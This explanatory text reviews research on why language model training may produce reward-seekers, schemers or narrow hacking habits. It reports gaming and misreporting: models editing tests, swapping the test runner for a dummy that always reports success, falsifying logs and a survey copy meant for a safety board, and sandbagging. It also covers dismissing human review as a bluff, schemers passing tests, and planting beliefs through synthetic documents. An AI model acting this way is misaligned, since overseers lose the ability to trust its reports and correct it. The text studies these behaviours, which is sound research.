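Different motivations can lead to the same score on the ImpossibleBench task described earlier, in which the right answer for one input is 2 but the test requires 3. The table compares four kinds of model on that task, assuming the model can edit the test and the grader doesn't check for edits. The last column describes what Mallen and Shlegeris call an honest test, in which developers credibly offer a high reward for harmful or useless behaviour.

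| Model | What it is after | Task with the wrong test | Honest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-follower | What the user or developer asked for | Writes the correct function and scores 0 | Declines |
| Reward-seeker | A high score on this attempt | Edits the test and scores 1 | Accepts |
| Schemer | A long-term goal that needs influence after training | Edits the test and scores 1 | Declines, to avoid exposure |
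| Mixture of narrow habits | Many small things, such as making failing tests pass | Edits the test and scores 1, if it has a habit that fits | Depends on its habits |

With a sound grader all four would pass, but here the last three earn the same reward. Geodesic simulated a similar case, with one aligned and one misaligned pattern that behaved identically in training. Both earned the same reward, so whichever was more common at the start became more dominant, and the reward curves didn't show which one it was.

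An honest test can distinguish some of these models only if the model believes the offer. A reward-seeker would also decline if it suspected that the developers would interrupt it and penalise the behaviour.

### Relatives of the reward-seeker

Mallen and Shlegeris define a fitness-seeker as a model that wants influence over its deployed behaviour for its own sake, or wants something that leads closely to it. The best-known example is a reward-seeker. A later post from the same group, Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), describes others. One kind cares only about the return on its current action, which is the sum of the later rewards that training credits to that action, with distant rewards counting for less. Language models are typically given a single score at the end of an attempt, and in that case this kind acts just like a model that wants reward for the whole attempt. Another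 kind wants to be deployed, and will give up reward if taking it would lead the developers to replace it with another model.

The post also gives a reason training might produce a fitness-seeker instead of a schemer. A schemer pursues reward because reward serves a further goal, and it would stop if something else served that goal better. If reasoning about the further goal is never useful in training, the circuits for it may waste away and leave a model that simply wants reward. A schemer may also lose reward by acting on its real goal at the wrong moment, for instance when it mistakes a test for a real opportunity.

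A counting argument suggests that training is more likely to produce scheming than fitness-seeking, because many long-term goals would lead a model to scheme, whereas only a few amount to fitness-seeking. One reader replied that the number of possible goals matters only if networks are about equally likely to learn each of them, so the argument needs evidence about how networks learn.

Narrow habits work only in situations that resemble the ones that formed them, so a model facing a new kind of training task may be able to predict what would score well but have no habit that produces it. Mallen and Shlegeris expect training to strengthen more general motives in such cases. But if developers use only a few types of grader, one habit for each may be enough.

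### Why the best-rewarded motive need not win

An agent that follows instructions loses reward whenever they conflict with the grader. In the earlier example, it passes 40 fewer tasks per thousand than an agent that tracks the grader. Mallen and Shlegeris conclude that when the reward is flawed, training generally favours other motives over the ones developers intend. Developers can narrow the gap by repairing graders, or by changing the training instructions to match what the grader rewards, as in inoculation prompting.

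Mallen and Shlegeris compare training to Bayesian inference, with reward as the evidence and everything else that makes a network likely to learn a motive as the prior. They therefore don't predict that a model will necessarily end up with the motive that earns the most reward. Suppose the odds start at 100 to 1 in favour of following instructions over seeking reward, and the whole training run multiplies the odds for reward-seeking by 20. Following instructions is still favoured by 5 to 1.

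This prior depends partly on pretraining, which gives the model habits copied from human text. A single general goal may need fewer parameters than many separate habits, but habits take less reasoning to apply. The intended motive may also have an advantage, because developers train models on documents that describe it.

Training can also leave the intended motive in place. A model that mostly follows instructions might learn a few narrow habits that earn reward when the instructions and the grader conflict, and training would then put little pressure on its main motive to change. Training might instead change the model's beliefs. If a model that tries to help loses reward for refusing to hard-code an answer, it may learn that developers want hard-coded answers. It would then side with the grader in conflicts because it is still trying to do what people want. It should stop doing so once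 someone convinces it that they want something else.

Developers also test models before release and retrain or reject those that behave badly. An open reward-seeker is then no longer the model most likely to be selected, because tests like the ones in the table can expose it. Mallen and Shlegeris hope that this selects for the intended motives, but warn that it may instead select for schemers good enough to pass the tests.

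### A toy model of competing skills

*Physics of RL* (2026) offers a mathematical model of when reward-seeking should spread. It divides rollouts into those in which the model reasons about getting reward and those in which it doesn't. Let $p$ be the chance of a reward-seeking rollout, $s_R$ the success rate of such rollouts and $s_L$ the success rate of the others. The expected reward is

$$J=p\,s_R+(1-p)\,s_L.$$

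The subscript $L$ stands for "local", since ordinary skill may consist of tricks that work on one task and don't transfer to others. If $s_R$ is higher than $s_L$, reward-seeking has a skill gap in its favour. This could happen on coding tasks because a model that thinks about hidden tests sometimes guesses requirements that the issue leaves out.

All three quantities can change during training. The following derivation uses plain gradient ascent with equal learning rates, a simple case of the model. Let each quantity be a sigmoid, $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$, of its own parameter, so that $p=\sigma(z)$, $s_R=\sigma(v)$ and $s_L=\sigma(w)$. The slope of a sigmoid is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, which gives

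$$\frac{dz}{dt}=p(1-p)(s_R-s_L),\qquad \frac{dv}{dt}=p\,s_R(1-s_R),\qquad \frac{dw}{dt}=(1-p)\,s_L(1-s_L).$$

In the first equation, reward-seeking becomes more common as long as it works better. In the other two, each skill improves in proportion to how often the model uses it.

Take $p=0.01$, $s_R=0.6$ and $s_L=0.4$. Reward-seeking then works half as often again as the ordinary approach, but the model rarely tries it. The pushes at the start are:

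| Parameter | Calculation | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to seek reward ($z$) | 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Skill at seeking reward ($v$) | 0.01 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 0.0024 |
| Ordinary skill ($w$) | 0.99 × 0.4 × 0.6 | 0.2376 |

Ordinary skill gets 99 times the push that reward-seeking skill gets because 99 rollouts in 100 use it. Reward-seeking starts with a large advantage, but solving the equations shows that ordinary skill catches up at a success rate of about 0.60. By then, the chance of a reward-seeking rollout has risen only from 1 percent to about 1.003 percent. Ordinary skill then pulls ahead, the first equation changes sign, and reward-seeking slowly becomes rarer.

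Reward-seeking can win on a single task if its advantage lasts long enough, which might happen if ordinary skill is slow to learn. It might also win without an initial advantage if skill at seeking reward improves very quickly with practice.

### Critical diversity

The result can reverse when training covers many tasks, because practice on one task may help on another. Suppose there are $N$ similar tasks, and each update on one task changes a given parameter on every other task by a fraction $c$ as much. The total push on that parameter is then

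$$1+(N-1)\,c$$

times what it would be with one task. Transfer at the same rate for all three parameters would only speed everything up equally, but the rates may differ. A model that learns to ask how its work will be graded can use that lesson on any graded task, while knowing the quirks of one codebase is of little use in the next.

In the extreme case, reward-seeking transfers completely ($c=1$) and ordinary skill doesn't transfer at all ($c=0$). The first two equations then gain a factor of $N$, and the third stays the same. With 99 tasks and the starting values above, the two skills would improve equally fast from the beginning. Reward-seeking can take over with fewer tasks, because it becomes more common while its advantage lasts. In numerical solutions of the equations, it dies out with 50 tasks and takes over with 55, if training continues long enough.

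*Physics of RL* calls this tipping point the critical diversity, meaning the smallest number of training environments at which reward-seeking ends up dominant. When $p$ is small, these equations depend almost entirely on the product of $N$ and $p$. A model that starts with reward-seeking in one rollout out of a thousand therefore needs about ten times as many tasks as one that starts at $p=0.01$, between 500 and 550. This relation is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, and *Physics of RL* reports roughly straight lines from its own simulations too. Weaker transfer also raises the critical diversity. If only a tenth of each reward-seeking update carries over to other tasks, the critical diversity for $p=0.01$ rises from just over 50 to about 500.

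In simulations with tasks that differed from one another, reward-seeking also became more likely as the number of environments grew, provided it gave an advantage on average and transferred no worse than ordinary skill. These simulations support Højmark and colleagues' view that training with many different graders favours a single strategy of attending to the grader. They cannot establish it, because nobody has measured the skill gaps and transfer rates in a real training run.

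One of the unrealistic assumptions listed in *Physics of RL* is that ordinary improvement at a task does not help rollouts that reason about reward. In practice, a model that reasons about its grader still has to write code, so ordinary skill would probably help it and make reward-seeking easier to learn. One reader thought the paper's model should account for how hard each skill is to learn. Reward-seeking may not be worth learning if it adds only a little to the ordinary skill a model already has. The reader also pointed out that arithmetic transfers well between tasks and has nothing to do with reward, so training on diverse tasks favours useful general skills of every kind.

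The post suggests testing the model by fine-tuning language models to have a known skill gap and a known rate of reward-seeking, then comparing training on one environment with training on several. With more environments, reward-seeking should be able to prevail even if it is rarer at the start.

### A race between honest work and bluffing

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) measured a related contest in small language models trained with GRPO. In their main task, the model receives some facts and rules and must say whether a statement follows from them. If it answers that the statement doesn't follow, it must list everything that does, and it receives a reward of $r$ only if a checker finds the list correct. If it answers that the statement follows, it always receives a reward of $b$, even without a proof, so it can bluff by giving this answer when the statement doesn't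 follow.

Let $p$ now be the share of the model's honest attempts that the checker accepts before training. An honest attempt earns $pr$ on average and a bluff earns $b$, so a simple comparison suggests that honesty should survive if $pr/b$ is above 1. Across seven combinations of model and task, no run above that value ended in collapse.

When the ratio was just below 1, the outcome depended on whether the model could improve in time. At a ratio of 0.95, a bluff earned slightly more reward, and honesty fell at first in all four runs with the real checker. But the model's honest attempts kept getting better, and by the end it gave the honest answer in 68 to 85 percent of the cases where bluffing was possible. In a control condition, honest answers received rewards at random, with the same average as at the start, so improving brought no extra reward, and honesty collapsed in all four runs.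 With a harder task and a ratio of 0.92, none of the three runs with the checker recovered fully within 160 steps, but they ended at 20 to 47 percent honest, compared with almost zero for the control.

The toy model predicts this kind of dependence on timing. An approach that earns more reward at first can lose to one that improves with practice, if the agent uses the second long enough to get good at it. But bluffing is a fixed answer that needs no reasoning about the grader, so the experiment doesn't show how reward-seeking itself would fare.

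The same experiments showed that rewarding honesty too much is risky. At a ratio of 3, two models that checked Python functions for bugs called about half of the correct functions buggy. A reward that strongly favours honesty can still help early in training. Bottman and Oblomkov first trained a model with a reward that gave nothing for bluffs, which improved its honest attempts. They then switched to a less favourable ratio of 0.92, and the model remained at least 67 percent honest.

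### Turner's objection

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) makes the best-known objection to the idea that training produces reward-seekers. Turner describes a person who trains an agent by pressing a button whenever the agent puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, and those computations are about rubbish and bins. The agent may later learn that the button controls its training. But no thought about the button has led to a reward, so training has given the agent no reason to want to press it.

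Turner also argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that want reward. Evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, but few humans have that goal. If an agent gets a reward only for reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red thing around, training selects equally for seeking reward, the object and red things.

Flawed graders weaken the second argument, because training selects against an agent that pursues the intended goal when that goal conflicts with the grader. Training still can't distinguish an agent that wants reward from one that habitually makes tests pass, so Turner's point remains a good reason not to infer a motive from a high score. Turner's point is a weaker objection to the claim that graders become authoritative, because that claim concerns only behaviour.

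In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025), Turner argues that models which hard-code the answers to tests are gaming a specification, which differs from trying to raise the reward signal. Turner was also writing about a more extreme kind of agent, one that reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. When Anthropic tried to lead a Claude model step by step towards rewriting its own reward function, the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

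One reader of that essay took a position in between. OpenAI's o3 seems to aim to solve "the task" in some coding contexts, even by new methods that training never rewarded. But the task it aims to solve is closer to what earns reward than to what people intended, and can include tampering with the tests. A model like that would treat its grader as authoritative without pursuing the reward signal itself.

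Turner has also made concessions about how reward-seeking might begin. In the original essay, Turner already allowed that a broad set of tasks could strengthen thoughts about reward, since every task would reinforce them while each task-specific habit would be reinforced only by its own task. This is much the same mechanism as critical diversity. In the later essay, Turner withdraws the argument that an agent can't learn to seek reward early in training because it doesn't yet know about reward. Language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about it from the start. Turner still predicts that ordinary training won't produce an agent of the extreme kind.

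### Hacks that training never finds

Mallen and Shlegeris believe that many current models finish training without using hacks that would have raised their reward, because the models never tried them, so training had nothing to reinforce. A model that loses reward for a clumsy hack may also stop trying anything similar and never find a subtler version that works.

The research group EleutherAI ran into this problem when it tried to produce reward hacking on purpose. Its *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind has its own vulnerable checker, and the problem descriptions contain hints that could help a model work out the flaw. A secure checker scores the same answers, so the difference between the two scores measures hacking.

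The researchers trained models from the Qwen 3 family, mainly those with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and varied the mix of exploits, the number of turns and the training settings. In the run they show, hacking rose about five times more slowly than reward. Even that rise overstates the amount of hacking, because many of the programs counted as hacks were genuine but faulty attempts that the vulnerable checker accepted. The models learned to hack at a useful rate only when the prompt told them to look for hacks, a setup the researchers considered too unlike real training.

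EleutherAI then fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35 percent of them. When the prompt didn't ask, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25 percent of cases, but Qwen did so in less than 5 percent. The models were equally able to hack, but Qwen had a weaker tendency to do it unprompted. EleutherAI suspects that this also explains the slow learning in the reinforcement runs, though those runs used smaller Qwen models and the researchers had not yet trained GPT-OSS in the same way.

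In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026), Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 on varied coding environments with flawed graders, without telling the models about the flaws. Both models found their first hacks fairly easily, helped by a task order that encouraged exploration. The researchers designed one environment so that no single trick would work on every problem, but GPT-OSS found one that did. It replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success.

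The starting model also mattered. GPT-OSS was more inclined to hack before training and learned to do so more thoroughly, often writing "let's cheat" in its reasoning. Kimi never found hacks in one environment based on real software repairs. Yudelson and Ivanov also write that Anthropic reportedly struggled to get Claude to find hacks without first prompting it or training it on documents describing them. A model's initial tendencies can therefore keep a well-rewarded behaviour from appearing in training at all, but this effect varies greatly between models.

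In one training run, the grader's reward influenced the models' behavior more than a written instruction that directly conflicted with it. Partway through training, when hacking was already earning reward, Yudelson and Ivanov added a prompt that forbade reward hacking in the strongest terms. Hacking and reward both dropped for a while and then rose again, and the models never mentioned the prompt in the transcripts the researchers read.

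### Narrow habits and their speed

Yudelson and Ivanov's best guess is that their models learned a set of hacks and a mild inclination to use them, but no general drive for reward. Such a drive should have produced about equal gains wherever there was a score to exploit, but the models gained most on tasks close to their training. In a maze environment where the model could have found the file that held the reward function, it usually didn't look, though it exploited the file successfully the few times it did.

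Habits of this kind are faster than reward-seeking. A model that knows how to overwrite a test can do so at once, while a reward-seeker must first work out what the grader is checking. Many training set-ups penalise long answers, so extra reasoning directly lowers reward. Yudelson and Ivanov used a slight length penalty and suggest it may be one reason their models explored so little.

Habits have the greatest speed advantage on familiar tasks. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that a general reward-seeker could also use quick habits for routine work, and reason about the grader only when no habit fits. Training on a narrow set of tasks would rarely require that reasoning, so being able to do it would give the reward-seeker little advantage. Yudelson and Ivanov's tasks were nearly all software engineering, and they acknowledge that more varied tasks or a longer run might have produced a more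 consistent reward-seeker.

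## Reasoning about graders in frontier training runs

If training favours reward-seeking over narrow habits, a model should think about graders more often in its reasoning as training goes on. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have searched for such thoughts at successive stages of their training runs. They looked mainly at the chain of thought, the text a model writes to itself before it answers or acts. Anthropic also examined activity inside the network.

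### Metagaming during the training of o3

In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya study part of the reinforcement learning that went into o3, before the model had any safety training. The word "metagaming" comes from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move within it. A model metagames when it reasons about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario in its prompt, for example by wondering whether hidden tests will run after it submits a patch. This counts as metagaming even if the model is wrong about the grader or unclear about whether it is being trained or tested. Late in the run, the model often confused training with testing.

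An automated monitor read chains of thought from successive checkpoints on hard engineering problems, which OpenAI uses internally to measure capability, and on alignment tests, which give a model an opportunity to lie, cheat or underperform on purpose. Metagaming became more common on both. A narrower measure counted only cases where the model remarked that its alignment was being tested. These rose from 2 to 20.6 percent on the alignment tests, although this stage of training included no alignment tasks. They stayed at zero on the engineering problems, so the model wasn't coming to see every task as an alignment test.

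When researchers asked the model afterwards to tell real transcripts from tests, later checkpoints did not do significantly better than earlier ones. The model had apparently become more inclined to mention tests and graders, but not much better at recognising them. Schoen and Nitishinskaya have also seen metagaming increase in more recent training runs.

The model came to write about "reward" more often and to search its surroundings more often for a grader it assumed was there. Højmark and colleagues found that, in some of their own tests, checkpoints from this run looked for the grader in up to a third of attempts. The model also developed a vocabulary that took extensive manual reading to decipher. Words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare early on and later referred mostly to unseen overseers. On five of the alignment tests, the model mentioned "Redwood", apparently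 after Redwood Research, more often than "OpenAI", and used the name loosely for things to do with deception, evaluation or alignment.

### Two checks on the rise

Schoen and Nitishinskaya checked whether a model might mention graders more often because it writes more. They used a test called Log Falsification, where the model has to record readings that exceed a permitted limit and can falsify them to avoid a penalty. Metagaming rose steadily on this test while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning can't explain the rise there, though it might contribute on other tests.

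Their other check used a question-and-answer test. They told the model that it was being evaluated and that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment, which gave it a reason to "sandbag", or deliberately underperform. In a second version, scoring *below* the threshold would block deployment. Both prompts mentioned the evaluation, so a growing habit of commenting on evaluations should have appeared in both versions. The researchers tried many definitions of evaluation awareness and found a significant rise only in the version that rewarded sandbagging.

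This may be because the first version makes the model choose between answering well and avoiding the consequences, so it matters how someone might react to its answers. In the second version, a good score serves every purpose, so the model gains nothing by working out who is watching. The result suggests that training strengthened a kind of reasoning the model uses when it has to make a decision about oversight.

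### More metagaming without more hacking

Successful reward hacking remained very low across all the training environments during the same period, which suggests that all this reasoning had not taught the model to cheat. The model also didn't adopt a villainous persona, as some models do after training on bad behaviour, and it showed no misaligned behaviour on a selection of tests from earlier research on reward hacking and broader misalignment.

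Its record on the alignment tests was mixed. In one, the model privately fills in a survey that will determine what it may do in a later deployment. It must then give a copy to a safety board, which will refuse any upgrades if the answers seem too power-seeking. The share of attempts with a misaligned action, such as falsifying the copy, fluctuated during training and ended close to where it started. On many other tests, the share increased or stayed high.

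The frequency of metagaming was also a poor guide to how often the model misbehaved. At the end of this stage, the monitor found metagaming in 54.9 percent of attempts at Log Falsification, and the model took a misaligned action in 95.2 percent. On the sandbagging test, the figures were 23.5 and 1.7 percent. Much of the difference may come from the prompts, since Log Falsification pushes the model hard towards a goal and the sandbagging test doesn't. In one sandbagging transcript, thinking about oversight even led the model to obey an instruction not to write code. It considered writing code anyway in its private reasoning, but decided against it because someone might inspect the record.

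Hacks rarely succeeded, so something else must explain why reasoning about graders became more common. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suspect that metagaming is generally useful for getting high reward. It could help without cheating, for instance by prompting the model to guess unstated requirements like those in the flawed benchmark tasks. Some of the reasoning may also have been useless, since training that scores whole attempts can reinforce remarks about graders that appear in a successful attempt but didn't contribute to its success.

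### A request and a planted hint

The alignment tests are elaborate stories, and a model's response may depend on whether it finds them believable. The researchers at first assumed that the model was trying to find out whether a scenario was real, but its reasoning seemed to concern the grader more. It would often correctly identify an alignment test, reason at length and still choose the misaligned action.

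*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a follow-up to the metagaming study, removes the story. The prompt directly tells the model what number to give, but a stray metadata field indicates that a different kind of number, an odd one, earns reward. This reverses the earlier transcript from Højmark and colleagues, in which the user asks for an odd number and the grader rewards even ones. The "gaming rate" in the follow-up is how often the model follows the metadata hint and gives an odd number.

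The researchers compared an early checkpoint, a late checkpoint and the production version of o3, which had been through safety training. The gaming rate rose during capabilities training and was lower again in the production model. Rewording the instructions changed the rate considerably, but the late checkpoint was always the most likely of the three to follow the hint. Other changes to the prompt tested particular explanations:

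| Change to the prompt | What the late checkpoint did |
|---|---|
| Field named "score" or "grade" | Followed the hint, and more often than earlier in training |
| Field named "cost", "loss" or "evaluation" | Did not follow the hint |
| Hint encoded in Brainfuck, a programming language notorious for being unreadable | Decoded it by reasoning alone, then followed it |
| Warning that using the hint would be misaligned, with increasingly emphatic prohibitions | Still followed the hint in some attempts |
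| Notice that a certain percentage of responses must be checked for compliance with the user's instructions | Reacted somewhat to the percentage, but still followed the hint in some attempts when a check was almost certain |
| Notice that a human will review the reasoning behind any response that violates the instructions | Still followed the hint in some attempts |

The renamed fields count against the simplest objection, that a model will use any conspicuous clue in a short prompt because it assumes the clue is there for a reason. A field called "cost" is as conspicuous as one called "reward", but the model followed only "reward". The same comparison rules out the explanation that the model simply prefers odd numbers. The result for "evaluation" is harder to explain, because the researchers group it with the negative names, but the word could easily describe something a model would want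 to raise.

### Whether the hint is a fair test

A model can still honestly interpret a planted hint in more than one way. The instruction and the metadata arrive in the same prompt, so a model could reasonably suppose that one person wrote both and that the metadata shows what that person really wants. A human employee who found this kind of contradiction on a form would probably ask about it. In the basic version, following the hint is therefore weak evidence that the model puts the grader above the user.

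The prohibitions make the user's wishes much clearer and are the strongest evidence in the experiment. But they leave some ambiguity, since a model can read an emphatic warning as part of a puzzle. One of the researchers reports that the model often convinced itself that the developer wanted to see whether it was "cunning" enough. When the prompt included a warning of human review, the model often concluded that it was a bluff, in one case because the dataset was too large for anyone to check.

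The notice about checks is ambiguous even for a model that cares only about its score. Suppose that following the hint earns one point, obeying the user earns nothing, and failing a check costs $k$ points. If a share $q$ of responses is checked, following the hint is worth

$$1-qk$$

points on average. If a failed check merely cancels the point, $k$ is 1 and following the hint is never worse than obeying, even when a check is certain. If $k$ is 2, a model that wants points should obey once more than half of all responses are checked. The notice mentions no penalty, so the model has to guess $k$. A model that keeps following the hint may therefore expect no real punishment, or disbelieve the notice, or be acting out of habit.

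The researchers acknowledge that the results are hard to interpret. They describe the experiment as measuring how the model's bias towards one reading of the prompt differs between checkpoints, which would make the comparison over time more informative than the rate at any one checkpoint. All three models saw the same ambiguous prompts, and the late checkpoint most often resolved the ambiguity in favour of the reward. Ambiguity alone does not explain that difference, but a model that had become better at noticing hints, or more suspicious of its prompts in general, might have changed in the same direction.

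A hint can also make a model look less focused on its grader than it is. Højmark and colleagues show a transcript in which a model sides with the users because it expects graders to reward that. In another, a model treats the grader's stated preference as a trap and follows OpenAI's leadership instead. GPT-5.5 likewise treated a contrast between the grader's and the user's preferences as a test and wrote the code the user preferred. The researchers picked these transcripts as illustrations, so they don't show how common the problem is, but they do show that a model can follow the user in such a test while thinking mainly about how it will be judged.

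### Speculation about graders in Claude Opus 4.8

Anthropic has found similar reasoning in its own models. The system cards it publishes when it releases models describe what automated reviewers and researchers saw in the training transcripts. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 covers a sample of several hundred thousand transcripts from much of the training process. Mentions of graders, checkers and hidden tests seemed more frequent than in earlier models. In roughly 0.1 percent of episodes, the model speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task's intent, for example by choosing an answer based on what a hidden test would probably catch.

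The published examples come from an early stage of training and involve ordinary office software. The prompts didn't say the work would be graded, though the bare computer and the very detailed requests may have revealed it. In one example, a user asks for a post to be added to a scheduling tool, with hashtags kept out of the text. The model reasons about what "the grader" will check, rereads the request, and concludes that the post must include the discount code and the link and that its text must contain no hashtags. It is using the instruction as evidence about the grade, as the argument about grader authority predicts. A careful worker would have listed the same requirements, though, so the user gets what they asked for.

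In another, less innocent example, a user asks for a lesson to stay hidden until a certain date and then go live automatically. According to the computer's clock, that date has already passed. A helpful assistant would tell the user this. The model instead guesses that the grader's clock might be set earlier, and reasons that it would enter the requested date if the software allowed it.

Anthropic called the growth in such speculation the most concerning trend in the training of Opus 4.8, because it may mean that the model prioritises appearing to succeed over succeeding. Anthropic did not clearly see reasoning this overt in the final model, which behaved better than its predecessors on most measures, including honesty about its own work. But a model that tries to please graders might also do well on tests, so these results are less reassuring than they sound. Claude Mythos Preview, another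 Anthropic model, reviewed the assessment at Anthropic's request and noted that none of the evaluations specifically tests for training-gaming. Anthropic agreed that it would ideally have better measurements.

### Awareness that stays out of the text

Counting how often a model writes about a grader misses any reasoning about the grader that it doesn't write down. Højmark and colleagues examined two o3 checkpoints on tests designed to reveal reward-seeking. The checkpoints reasoned openly about a grader in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts, but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent.

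Anthropic looked for unwritten reasoning in Opus 4.8 using a natural language autoencoder, a tool that translates the network's internal activity at a single token into a short description in words. The researchers sampled tens of thousands of training episodes and applied the tool to 50 random tokens in each. A Claude model then judged whether each description was about a grader. In around 5 percent of episodes, it found awareness of a grader even though neither the prompt nor the model's own text had mentioned one. The researchers also checked for "exploitative" awareness, meaning that the model was adapting its behaviour to game the grader instead of doing the task as intended. They found this in 0.5 percent of all episodes, including some whose prompts did mention grading.

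The 5 percent could be far too low or too high. If one token in a hundred involves thoughts about a grader, a random sample of 50 tokens will include such a token only about 40 percent of the time. But if a single flagged token is enough to count an episode, a false alarm on one token in a thousand would by itself flag nearly 5 percent of episodes. Anthropic has some evidence from other experiments that the tool's output isn't simply made up, but it doesn't trust the method to give precise rates. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, raises a related worry about the whole assessment, which is that the evaluators come largely from the same family as the model they evaluate, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

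### Steering against the grader

Less than two weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, gave a more thorough account. The researchers analysed a different version of that model, so the results may not hold exactly for the released version. They sorted coding environments by the risk that a model could exploit a language-model judge for more reward. Unspoken grader awareness was considerably more common in the high-risk environments, and exploitative awareness occurred almost exclusively in them.

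The researchers found similar evidence with a second method. They compared the network's activity on a plain sentence about an assistant writing code with its activity on versions that also mentioned training and grading. The difference is a direction inside the network that roughly represents "someone is grading this". Activity in the high-risk environments lay closer to that direction, especially in the transcripts that the autoencoder had flagged, which makes it less likely that the flags were just errors.

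In the high-risk environments, awareness also increased from one training snapshot to the next. Most of the increase was in passive awareness, a background belief that someone would grade the work. A monitor that read only the chain of thought also recorded an increase but flagged far fewer episodes.

The researchers then weakened the grading direction while the model worked. The model less often flagged minor decisions as judgement calls, advertised its own good conduct, or declared that it had followed the user's instructions. The reward that judges gave for its behaviour also fell, and it fell most when the researchers suppressed the direction for exploiting a judge through style. The substance of the code was mostly unaffected. The declarations of obedience illustrate a problem this kind of training can create. It is easier for a model to say it has followed instructions than to follow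 them, and a judge that rewards signs of obedience can teach it to say so.

This is the best evidence from any of these training runs that thoughts about a grader affect behaviour and earn reward, but the effects are superficial. Anthropic observed no dramatic rise in misbehaviour when it suppressed grader awareness, and it did not test whether strengthening that awareness would make the model cheat more. Steering also doesn't always give such clear results. When OpenAI's researchers steered o3 along a direction contrasting evaluation with deployment, the model behaved better on some tests and worse on others. In some cases, steering either way removed the misaligned actions. Schoen and Nitishinskaya took this as a sign that, at least for o3, the contrast between evaluation and deployment is not the concept that matters.

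### What the reasoning reveals about motive

A model could have almost any motive for thinking about a grader. Someone who wants to do a job well may ask how the client will check it, and so may someone who only wants to be paid. The hashtag example fits both motives. The lesson date example is better evidence of motive, because the model considers doing something that would satisfy a confused grader but not help the user. Even so, the model may have believed that satisfying the grader was its job.

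When a model does put the grader first, its reasoning doesn't show whether it is a simple reward-seeker or a schemer, because schemers have just as much reason to think about reward. Readers of the toy experiment disagreed about whether it could separate the two. One thought it works rather like the honest test described earlier, since a schemer would be foolish to reveal itself by taking such obvious bait. On this view, a model that follows the hint is probably close to a simple reward-seeker.

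One of the researchers disagreed. The late checkpoint had only been through capabilities training, so it had little reason to learn that looking misaligned had bad consequences. It often persuaded itself that nobody would catch it, or that the developers wanted it to use the hint. A schemer might also judge, correctly, that a company wouldn't retrain it for cheating on a toy problem. The other reader still thought a coherent schemer would be unwise to take the risk. The researcher concluded about o3 at this stage that "we can't tell what it is", and also doubted that this model was secretly pursuing a long-term goal, because it couldn't sustain work on long tasks.

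Grader authority concerns only behaviour, so it depends on what the model would have done if it had believed that the grader wanted something else. A transcript shows how the model behaved under only one set of beliefs, and a model that reads about a grader's preference in its prompt may suspect a trap. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs through further training.

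## An experiment that changes what a model believes its grader wants

When the same behaviour satisfies both the user and the grader, it can't show which of them a model serves. Simpler systems have the same problem. In one well-known case, researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. As long as the coin stayed there, nobody could tell from its play that it wasn't looking for coins.

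Højmark and colleagues measure reward-seeking by changing what a language model believes its grader wants and checking whether its behaviour changes too. They planted these beliefs through further training, because a model may distrust a statement about its grader in the prompt.

### Planting a belief

Synthetic document finetuning trains a model on invented documents written as though some claim were true. The researchers describe an imaginary world in a few paragraphs, such as one in which OpenAI's grader rewards a certain style of code. A language model extracts the facts from this description and expands them into about 4,600 memos, articles, forum threads and other texts, roughly 10 million tokens in all. The researchers then train the model under study to predict these texts, as in pretraining. The later test prompts don't mention the planted facts, so the model has to recall them.

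Most of the experiments concern three choices of Python style that make little or no difference to whether a program works correctly. The choices are whether to build a list with a compact expression called a list comprehension or with a longer for-loop, whether to put text in single or double quotation marks, and whether to catch errors and continue or let the program stop at once. In one of the documents, an engineer reviewing a colleague's code says that OpenAI's graders reward comprehensions and that programs using them pass 96 percent of quality checks. In another, OpenAI executives tell a staff meeting why the company insists on double quotation marks.

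The documents describe what people and graders want, but never how AI models respond. If the documents showed models adopting a style, the model under study might just imitate those models. The researchers also dropped two features of the usual method: a marker at the start of each document and a share of ordinary web text. Earlier researchers had used these to stop planted facts from coming up where they weren't relevant. With those features, the model could answer questions about the planted facts but often failed to use them when it wrote code.

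As Højmark and colleagues note, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues had already given a model false beliefs about what reward models prefer in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). The model behaved accordingly. They also trained it to exploit these preferences and conceal this, so that four teams of investigators could try to discover its objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later released a replication of that model for other researchers to practise on. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues used the planted beliefs to help build a reward-seeker, whereas Højmark and colleagues use them to test models whose loyalties they don't know.

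### Why one belief is not enough

Suppose the documents convince a model that its grader rewards comprehensions, and it starts writing them. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may have concluded that users like comprehensions, because a sensible developer would build a grader that rewards what users like. Højmark and colleagues call this second case, in which the model is still serving the user, belief transfer.

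Belief transfer ruined the first version of the researchers' experiment. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional European regulation that requires comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with European law, so it wrote comprehensions. The other test models made similar inferences. Their behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever party the documents described, so the researchers couldn't use the shift to tell which party a model had learned to please.

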